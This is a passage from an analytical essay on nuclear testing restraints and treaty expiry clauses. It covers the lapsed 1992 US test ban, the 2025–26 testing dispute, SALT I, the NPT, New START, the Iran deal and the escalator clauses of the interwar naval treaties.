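- From October 1992 through June 1993, the United States could not test underground at all.
- From July 1993, the president could test only after sending Congress an annual report and waiting 90 days, during which Congress could block the plan by joint resolution. The limit was five tests in any reporting period and 15 over four fiscal years.
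- After 30 September 1996, all underground tests would stop "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

The 15 tests were mainly for making warheads safer. Designers could test only weapons fitted with modern safety features, such as explosives that resist accidental detonation and plutonium cores that survive a fire. One test in each period could be for reliability, if the president certified that it was vital to national security and Congress did not object. Britain could also conduct one test in each period, which counted toward the American limit. Each report had to include a plan for a worldwide test ban by the end of September 1996, which was also the deadline for the tests.

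The United States used none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the initial pause on the condition that no other country tested. China tested in October, but Clinton extended the pause again. The pause also stopped British testing, because Britain tested its weapons in Nevada. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) includes a photograph of the tower for Icecap, a joint US-British test that was almost ready in 1992.

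### Did the 1998 tests lift the ban?

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. On a plain reading, India's first explosion ended the American ban on testing. Under the text, a test by any "foreign state" is enough, with no minimum yield and no finding required from the president or anyone else. The prohibition "is lifted" at the time of the foreign test, and no clause restores it. North Korea has since met the same condition six times, between 2006 and 2017.

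Clinton imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan and did not test. The American pause continued after its condition lapsed, but from then on it depended on presidential policy, which administrations of both parties reaffirmed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) cites the policy reviews of the first Trump administration in 2018 and the Biden administration in 2022.

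Congress has never fixed the clause. It kept the condition when it rewrote the section in 2013, according to the U.S. Code. On 18 December 2025 it enacted the sentence again, in *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), with the 1996 date unchanged. The words "after this date" still refer to 1996, and three countries have tested since then, though a lawyer could argue that Congress can't have meant to pass a prohibition with no effect.

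### A treaty waiting for 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the worldwide ban that the 1992 law anticipated, opened for signature in September 1996. It prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. The United States interprets this "zero-yield" standard as banning experiments that produce any self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which use too little plutonium or compress it too weakly to start such a reaction, remain legal.

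The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to ensure that no country would be bound while another capable of building a bomb stayed outside, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. India, which objected to being named, has never signed, and neither have Pakistan and North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

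Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. Russian officials said they wanted parity with the United States and would keep their testing moratorium as long as the Americans kept theirs, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026). As of December 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have all ratified it. Russia's revocation brought the number of those states still missing to nine.

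The treaty's condition for entry into force has therefore never been met, although most of the world behaves as if it had. International law obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose until they make clear that they will not join. The United States came close to doing so in October 2025, when it told the United Nations that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification. The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

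### A substitute for the explosions

Clinton attached six conditions, called safeguards, to American support for the test ban treaty in August 1995. Under Safeguard F, the president would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defence and energy told him they could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent as safe and reliable. In the defence act for fiscal 2003, Congress wrote into law a related annual assessment, in which the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, report on the condition of the stockpile.

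The 1992 trigger for testing was another country's behaviour, whereas the trigger under Safeguard F is the United States' insufficient knowledge of its own weapons. Rusten writes that the secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that no such problem requires a test. The withdrawal clause has never operated, because there is no treaty in force to withdraw from. The annual review still takes place, and it produces a written judgment that a president who wants to test would have to overrule or ignore.

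The directors can make that judgment because of stockpile stewardship, a programme that began in 1993. A full test showed whether a weapon worked, while stewardship examines parts of that question separately. Technicians take sample warheads apart and look for ageing. Physicists compress plutonium with explosives in subcritical experiments and measure how it behaves. They put the results into computer models of the whole explosion and check the models against records of past tests. When a part has changed with age, they can estimate whether the weapon will still work. By May 2024 the United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments since the pause began.

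Simulation depends on data from past nuclear tests. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian ones and 45 Chinese ones. Simulation is also more reliable for designs close to those already tested, so some analysts fear that new warheads could lead to demands for new tests. The people who certify the stockpile run the laboratories that receive stewardship funding, which gives them some interest in finding that simulation works. However, they would also run any return to testing.

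### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, about an hour before he was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says*, 2025). Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Four days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the order meant "non-critical explosions" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). President Putin told officials to prepare options for resuming tests.

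The administration then gave a different justification. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its work by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as saying that "equal basis" in the president's order referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria. China called the charge an outright lie, and Russia also denies testing.

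The public evidence is inconclusive. American officials cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, which they took to be an explosion of about 10 tons. The treaty organisation, which can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said they were far too weak for it to determine their cause. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling muffles an explosion's signal by a factor of 7 to 70, so a decoupled explosion of 70 to 700 tons could produce a 10-ton signal. A small earthquake could also have produced it. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such disputes, but they are unavailable because the United States, China and some other states have not ratified it.

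The accusation against China hardly matters legally, because the American ban lapsed in 1998. Politically, it revives the reasoning of 1992, that a foreign test would free the United States to test again. But India and Pakistan announced their tests, whereas China denies this one, and the government declaring that the condition has been met is now also the one that wants to be released from the restraint.

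American officials have been inconsistent about their intentions. In January 2026 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, said the decision was the president's (Salem, *NNSA's Williams*, 2026). In February another State Department official said the country was ready for low-yield tests (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, after DiNanno testified to Congress, that the United States was preparing to resume underground tests. Kimball cites an internal NNSA plan to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028.

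As far as public reports show, no state has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off an underground blast in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the US administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. If the visits include radiation monitoring during experiments, as a former NNSA head proposed in 2023, they could address the dispute that seismometers cannot resolve.

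### Why did one pause collapse and another last?

The gap between a party's release and its next test varied from months to decades:

| Promise | Event that released the party | Its next test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958 | Soviet test, 1 November 1958 | 15 September 1961 | 34 months |
| Soviet Union, 1959 | French test, 13 February 1960 (arguably) | 1 September 1961 | 18 months |
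| Soviet Union, March 1986 | American test, 10 April 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 10 months |
| United States, 1992 law | Indian test, 11 May 1998 | None reported by December 2026 | More than 28 years |

Secret preparation helps explain how quickly the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 more than why it resumed. A government prepares in secret because it is already inclined to end a pause, though the chance to surprise its rival makes ending it more attractive. The United States could hardly prepare a surprise return to testing now. Its stated goal is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal 2010. The president could waive safety and environmental rules by declaring an emergency, but Congress and rival governments would probably still have warning.

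The United States has clearly not refrained from testing to save money. For fiscal 2026 the NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research and engineering programme that includes much of stockpile stewardship, $1.1 billion more than the year before, though some of that spending would continue if testing resumed.

Reputation had some influence in 1998, when an American test would have undercut the case against India and Pakistan. It did not stop Khrushchev, who resumed testing on the day that leaders of the non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade. It also did not stop the United States from casting the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the test ban in October 2025. Domestic opinion may matter more. The Arms Control Association cites a 2024 survey in which 75 percent of Americans supported the global moratorium, and a unanimous resolution by the legislature of Nevada,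 where the tests would take place.

The availability of a substitute for testing fits the record best. Neither side had one in 1961, and the Soviet Union, which had carried out less than half as many tests as the United States, had much to gain from a new series. By 1998 the United States had five years of stockpile stewardship, which maintains weapons without nuclear explosions, and the world's largest archive of test data. A freeze on testing preserves that lead, and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up. Supporters of testing reply that these rivals are already catching up in secret. A National Research Council study quoted by the Hoover Institution found that hydronuclear tests would be of limited value in maintaining the American stockpile. That weakens the case for the United States to match such tests, although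 it does not address their value for designing new weapons.

The order of events complicates this explanation, because Congress imposed the pause before stewardship began, over the objections of a White House that considered testing essential. The pause created the need for a substitute for testing, and stewardship then made the pause tolerable after its legal basis had gone. The end of the Cold War also helped by removing much of the demand for new warheads. There are too few cases to separate the two effects cleanly. Events since October 2025 come closest to separating them, because rivalry has returned while the laboratories still report no technical need to test.

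The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes to turn that finding into law by requiring the NNSA administrator to certify that a test is technically necessary before it can take place. This would replace a condition that lapsed in 1998 with one that would still restrain testing. But the president appoints the administrator, and a president determined to test could look for someone willing to sign the certification.

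## What happened to restraints that carried an expiry date?

An expiry date avoids the kind of confusion that surrounds the American testing law of 1992, but it does not settle what the parties will want when it arrives. The agreements in this section range from a ban on bombing from balloons, signed in 1899, to the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which tied its dates to a finding by inspectors.

### The ban on bombs from balloons

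Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons for the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and a subcommittee agreed to make the ban permanent. William Crozier, an American army captain, then argued for a limited term. The balloons of the day drifted with the wind, and nobody could aim a bomb from one, so a ban gave up little military advantage and spared bystanders. But he thought a steerable aircraft might one day hit a decisive point in a battle, end the fighting sooner and save lives. He did not want to permanently ban a weapon that nobody had experience using. The conference agreed to a five-year ban.

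The expiry date was therefore a proxy for a capability, since Crozier's real condition was accuracy. Five years was a guess at when the question would be worth revisiting.

The ban was also narrow. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", but it applied only in a war between parties and stopped applying once a state outside the declaration joined the fighting. It did not prevent anyone from developing aircraft.

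The ban ended for every party on 4 September 1905. The Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records that this included China, which had ratified it less than ten months earlier. Russia and Japan, both parties, fought almost all of their war under the ban and signed the peace a day after it expired. They had not bombed each other from the air, but neither had an aircraft suited to the task.

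By the second Hague conference, in 1907, inventors had flown powered airships and aeroplanes. Delegates renewed the ban until "the close of the Third Peace Conference" (*Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1915). The First World War prevented that conference, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force. But progress in flight had made the great powers more reserved, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Of these powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the declaration. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and Austria-Hungary signed without ratifying.

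On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, threw small bombs from an aeroplane at Ottoman camps in Libya. Italy had accepted the 1899 ban on such attacks, which had since expired, but not the 1907 ban, so the bombing violated neither. The 1907 declaration did not apply to the First World War because several of the belligerents were not parties.

The first declaration expired as written, and the second never operated. The delegates of 1907 did agree on one permanent but weaker rule. They added the words "by whatever means" to the existing ban on attacking undefended towns, so that it covered bombing from the air.

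### A missile freeze that outlasted its term

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years, at about 1,710 for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union. American officials could accept the smaller number because the United States led in bombers and in putting several warheads on one missile, neither of which the freeze limited. But many senators would not accept a smaller number permanently, and the Senate asked that any later treaty set equal limits.

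Both sides used the five years to prepare. Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, told Congress that he could support the arms agreements only if it also paid for new submarines and bombers. The two countries went on adding warheads to the missiles they kept.

The freeze expired on 3 October 1977, before negotiators had finished its successor. A few days earlier, each government had announced that it would keep to the old limits while the talks continued if the other did the same. The Soviet navy later removed missile tubes from older submarines as new ones entered service. The successor treaty, SALT II, never took effect, but President Reagan also followed a policy of not undercutting existing agreements until May 1986, more than eight years after the freeze had expired.

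The expiry date did not force a choice in 1977 because both governments expected a new treaty soon and did not want to spoil the talks. The freeze was also easy to keep, since it barely limited warheads or new types of missile.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five states to possess nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The two superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, and both the first American draft, in 1965, and the Soviet draft of 1967 provided for this. *Networked Nonproliferation* traces the treaty's 25-year term to America's European allies, who feared for their security and their economies. American officials had hoped that regular review conferences would satisfy states with such fears,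 but the conferences were not enough.

The term in the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked differently from the one in SALT I. The treaty provided for a conference 25 years after it took effect, where a majority of the parties would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The text did not offer simple termination as a choice, so the parties were deciding only how long the treaty should continue.

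In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. Supporters already had a majority, but they wanted a decision that nobody would resent, so they accepted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution seeking a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. One goal was to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators met it, but that treaty has still not taken effect, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

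In 1995, states without nuclear weapons gave up a source of leverage over the nuclear powers by agreeing to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Until then, the nuclear powers had faced a scheduled decision on the treaty's future. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. But a series of fixed extensions would have given the same leverage to any state that wanted to weaken the treaty.

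### New START and what has followed it

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The term was ten years, with one extension of up to five. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have ended, the two governments agreed to use the extension. The treaty allowed no further extensions, so any later limit required a new agreement.

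Most of New START's procedures stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow research body, described what remained as good-faith commitments to the numerical limits. Those commitments largely held, though FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes a US government finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

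In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied. NIPP (2026), an American research institute, records that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump wrote that it was badly negotiated and that Russia was "grossly" violating it. He wanted a modernised treaty instead.

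No treaty has limited the two arsenals since, and only a conditional Russian promise remains. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials have made no matching promise, and the State Department's Thomas DiNanno has pointed out that the United States holds warheads in reserve that it could deploy. Axios reported in February that negotiators had discussed an informal six-month understanding, which American officials did not confirm.

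Practical obstacles probably also restrain both sides. The quickest way to expand is "uploading", or loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, but doing so across a whole missile force takes years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia could quickly get ahead if both sides uploaded. As late as October, Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argued that the Trump administration would be right to upload, which suggests that it had not openly begun, though no inspectors can now check.

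Some older arrangements survive. In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that understandings about ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place, according to Kunitsyna, a reporter for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. These understandings reduce the risk of a false alarm but set no limits on weapons or forces. In October RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming arms control talks.

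On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to accept a cap. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

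As in 1977, Russia offered to observe the limits if the United States did too. This time the United States declined to say it would, and the two sides were not negotiating a successor.

### The Iran deal: dates joined to a finding

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union taking part. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

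The parties to the Iran nuclear deal gave each restriction its own expiry date. They counted the United Nations dates from 18 October 2015, when the deal was formally adopted, and the nuclear dates from 16 January 2016, when Iran had made its first reductions.

| Restriction | Planned end | Could a finding by inspectors end it sooner? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN limits on arms sales | October 2020 | Yes | Ended on the date |
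| UN limits on missile technology | October 2023 | Yes | Ended on the date, though the EU and Britain kept their own |
| UN resolution behind the deal, with its procedure for restoring sanctions | October 2025 | No | Britain, France and Germany restored sanctions three weeks earlier |
| Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment site | January 2026 | No | Iran renounced it in January 2020 |
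| Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and a stock of no more than 300 kg | January 2031 | No | Iran exceeded both from July 2019 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts, and of uranium ore | January 2036 and January 2041 | No | Iran stopped this monitoring from February 2021 |

Some of Iran's duties had no end date. It promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and it remained bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its ordinary inspections.

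Relief could come earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reached its "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Ordinary inspections check that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it has declared. For the broader conclusion, the agency must also find no sign of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. This requires an "additional protocol", an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The work takes years even in a cooperative country. Japan's protocol took effect in 1999, and the agency first reached the conclusion for Japan in 2004.

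If the agency had reached it for Iran, the UN limits on arms and missiles would have ended at once. The European Union would have lifted most of its remaining nuclear-related sanctions, and the American administration would have asked Congress to repeal the laws behind its own sanctions. The caps on enrichment would have stayed in place until their expiry dates.

Iran began to apply the protocol in January 2016, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran exceeded the nuclear limits in steps from 2019 and stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction. Without the protocol's access or satisfactory explanations, the agency could not reach the conclusion.

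The restrictions that the finding could have ended early expired on their scheduled dates without it. Each was set to end on its date or when the agency made the finding, whichever was earlier, so the lack of a finding could not extend it. The UN limits on missile technology therefore ended in October 2023, when inspectors knew less about Iran's programme than they had in 2016. A "whichever is later" rule would have kept those limits in force, but Iran's government would almost certainly have refused it. The agency has to be satisfied that nothing is hidden in an entire country before it can make the finding, so Iran would have had no assurance that the restrictions would ever end.

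The deal also had a mechanism for restoring the old UN sanctions, which diplomats called "snapback". Any participant that believed another was seriously failing to perform could notify the UN Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, after the council had rejected its proposal to extend the arms limits. Most council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal.

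Snapback itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the council was to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear program. By then the deal had collapsed. The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

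Britain, France and Germany had to act by mid-September or risk losing the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, known as snapback. They notified the UN Security Council on 28 August, 51 days before that power expired, and offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged that Iran had not done enough. A resolution to keep sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

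Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid and declared on 18 October that the UN resolution had expired. Under the resolution's text, it would expire that day only if the earlier sanctions had not returned, so the two sides disagree about whether the restrictions are still in force. By November 2026 Washington and Tehran had settled into what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls a frozen war of rival blockades.

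Snapback worked as written, since one group of parties restored the sanctions even though two permanent members of the Security Council objected. It did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear program or the inspectors' access. The approaching expiry of the snapback power also left less time for bargaining, because a government about to lose a power has a reason to use it while it can.

### Why do states choose a limited term?

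*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) presents a formal model that treats a limited term as insurance. Limited terms should then be more common when the future is more uncertain and when states are more averse to risk, and less common when they are hard to arrange. These predictions held up strongly in a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

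An earlier model concerns uncertainty about who will gain more from the agreement itself. States can sign for a limited period, learn from experience how the gains divide, and then renegotiate. The main obstacle is "noise", meaning changes in the outcome that the agreement did not cause. More noise makes it harder to learn how the agreement is working, and so makes renegotiation less valuable. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, found that the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model. The European allies could not know in 1968 how the treaty would affect them, and by 1995 they had 25 years of experience with it.

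Events outside the treaty seem to have strongly affected what happened to New START. By 2026, the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal mattered more to American policy than anything the United States and Russia had learned from 15 years under the treaty.

Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that a limited term can also make a promise firmer. A state may keep a five-year promise with no easy exit more reliably than a permanent one that it can leave on six months' notice, as the United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002. Koremenos adds that states should be less likely to break an agreement designed for uncertainty, because uncertainty is a major reason for breaking agreements. These findings explain how states design treaties, but they don't show that a particular restraint was strong enough or that the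 danger had passed when it ended.

### Does an expiry date invite waiting?

Critics of expiry dates say that a party can keep its promise, use the time to prepare, and break out lawfully as soon as the promise expires. A simple model shows when this should worry us. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each party per year than an arms race. Cheating is worth 4 more than the race to the cheater in the year it happens, but the race then begins for good. If the parties know that this year is the last, each does better by cheating, which gains it 4 instead of 2. Since they can expect betrayal in the last year, they have no reason to hold back in the year before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

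Now suppose the restraint has a chance *q* each year of continuing into the next. Keeping the promise is then worth 2 + 2*q* + 2*q*<sup>2</sup> + …, or 2/(1 − *q*), which is at least 4 when *q* is one half or more. On these invented numbers, an expiry date does no harm as long as the parties think renewal is at least as likely as not, but it undermines the agreement when they are confident that renewal will not come.

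The record is broadly consistent with this. The superpowers observed the SALT I limits after 1977 because they expected a successor. Putin's 2025 offer did not lead to a mutual promise, at a time when the American government wanted a different kind of treaty. The parties did prepare under several of these agreements, but mostly in areas the agreements left open. The Hague declaration did not restrict aircraft development, SALT I did not restrict warheads, and New START did not limit warheads in storage.

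Iran provides the critics' best evidence, though that evidence is mixed. The deal allowed some research on advanced centrifuges and let Iran expand enrichment in its later years. President Obama acknowledged in an April 2015 interview that by years 13 to 15 the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero. (The State Department said afterwards that he had been describing a world without a deal.) But Iran exceeded the limits 14 months after the American withdrawal, when the enrichment caps still had more than eleven years to run. The expiry dates did more damage in Washington, where Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. A party that fears the end of a restraint may abandon it early because it sees little value in a few more years.

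Some states also gain by waiting, regardless of what a treaty says. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives up the chance to bargain later from a stronger position if it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. Such a state may join a short-term agreement when it would not join a permanent one. China's refusal to join nuclear talks "at this stage" fits this argument, although China also says that the two larger nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first.

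The standard defence of expiry dates is that there would have been no agreement without them. The evidence for this is strongest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since both superpowers had drafted a treaty of unlimited duration and their allies would not accept it. The defence is also plausible for SALT I, because the Senate disliked unequal numbers, and for the Iran nuclear deal, because Iran's negotiators insisted that the country should eventually have the same rights as any other party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is weakest for the balloon ban, because the subcommittee had accepted a permanent ban before Crozier spoke, although the great powers might have abandoned a permanent ban once they had aircraft worth using.

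What a treaty requires when its expiry date arrives matters at least as much as whether it has one. After 2021, New START's terms allowed no further extension, so it would end unless the parties negotiated a new agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference only had to choose how the treaty would continue, so a state that wanted it to end could not simply wait for it to expire.

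## How did treaties deal with weapons that had not yet been built?

An expiry date leaves future weapons to future negotiators, but some treaties tried to provide for them in the text. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 limited the size of warships, and the later two let those limits rise if the fleet of a country outside the treaty became a threat. The limits on battleships rose twice in fifteen months, each time by a written procedure. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, including defences that nobody had yet invented. After a long argument about what it covered, the United States left it.

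### Battleships on paper

In 1921 Britain ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons and was designing battleships with 18-inch guns. American yards were building ships of more than 43,000 tons, and Japan planned ships to match. The Washington Treaty of February 1922 ended all of these projects. The treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), barred new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) above 35,000 tons and guns with a calibre (barrel width) above 16 inches. It also capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

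The drafters expected technology to change. A party that thought new circumstances had affected its security could ask for a conference, and the United States was to call one after eight years to consider scientific developments. But the limits could change only if all five powers agreed.

Navies then competed in ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited, especially cruisers just under its 10,000-ton ceiling. The London Treaty of 1930 therefore capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy could not settle their own rivalry and did not accept these caps. Britain feared that the two would build fleets that threatened it in the Mediterranean, so the three powers added an escalator clause, which the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) called an afterthought.

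### One party's opinion was enough

The clause was Article 21 of the treaty, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces. It worked as follows:

1. One of the three powers concluded that new construction by an outsider had materially affected its security. Its own opinion was sufficient.
2. It told the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which type of ship, and why.
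3. It could then exceed its cap at once, without a waiting period.
4. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

American officials disagreed about whether the last step would entitle the United States to more heavy cruisers if Britain increased its light ones, and they never settled the point.

Britain invoked the clause in July 1936. The caps applied to each navy's tonnage on 31 December of that year, so navies had to dispose of old ships above the cap by then. Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000, mainly because other European states had begun or planned more than 70 submarines. The United States claimed the same increase. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate increase was about 28,000 tons, but it wanted to keep extra submarines as well.

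Britain had not claimed any submarines, so American officials insisted that Japan invoke the clause, Article 21, in its own right. In December a Japanese diplomat asked whether Washington would object if Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation". The clause required new construction by a country not bound by the same limits, but he mentioned none. The State Department's reply, attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of its own security as long as it used Article 21. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December that it would keep 15,598 extra tons of submarines, according to Press' *British and Japanese Naval Policy* (1936). The treaty expired three days later.

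### The clauses of 1936

By then Japan had walked out of the talks on a successor because the other powers would not accept a common upper limit for all fleets. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty, which limited individual ships but no longer limited the size of fleets. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, defended the looser terms to the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), arguing that the Washington Treaty had collapsed because it was rigid and that a flexible treaty might last longer.

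The new treaty had several ways to loosen its limits. The table sets the three that mattered most for battleships beside the earlier clauses.

| Clause | Who could invoke it | What had to happen | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922, Article XXI | Any party | New circumstances affected its security, in its own opinion | None stated | A conference, which could amend the treaty by agreement |
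| 1930, Article 21 | Britain, Japan or the United States | An outsider's construction affected its security, in its own opinion | None | Its cap rose, and the others could raise theirs in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4 | Nobody, since it was automatic | A Washington Treaty power had not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | None | The gun limit became 16 inches |
| 1936, Article 25 | Any party | An outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits | Three months | All parties could exceed the limits on ships and guns until the treaty expired |
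| 1936, Article 26 | Any party | Any other change affected its security, in its own opinion | Three months | Parties could alter that year's building programme, within the limits |

Article 25 had a stricter trigger than the 1930 clause because it required a fact about the ships of a country outside the treaty. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* also set out a fuller procedure. The party invoking the clause had to state exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits, and why. All the parties then consulted to try to keep the departures as small as possible. If they had not agreed on a new limit after three months, each was free to build what it liked.

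The parties would have little trouble knowing what the others were building, because each had to announce its programme every year and give the size, speed and guns of every ship at least four months before laying the keel. But Article 25 depended entirely on what countries outside the treaty were doing, and they had no duty to disclose it.

### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

Britain had pressed for the 14-inch limit, largely to save money. Hull wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that in January 1937 Britain was preparing to tell Tokyo that every other major naval power had accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had declined on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The limit therefore became 16 inches on 1 April.

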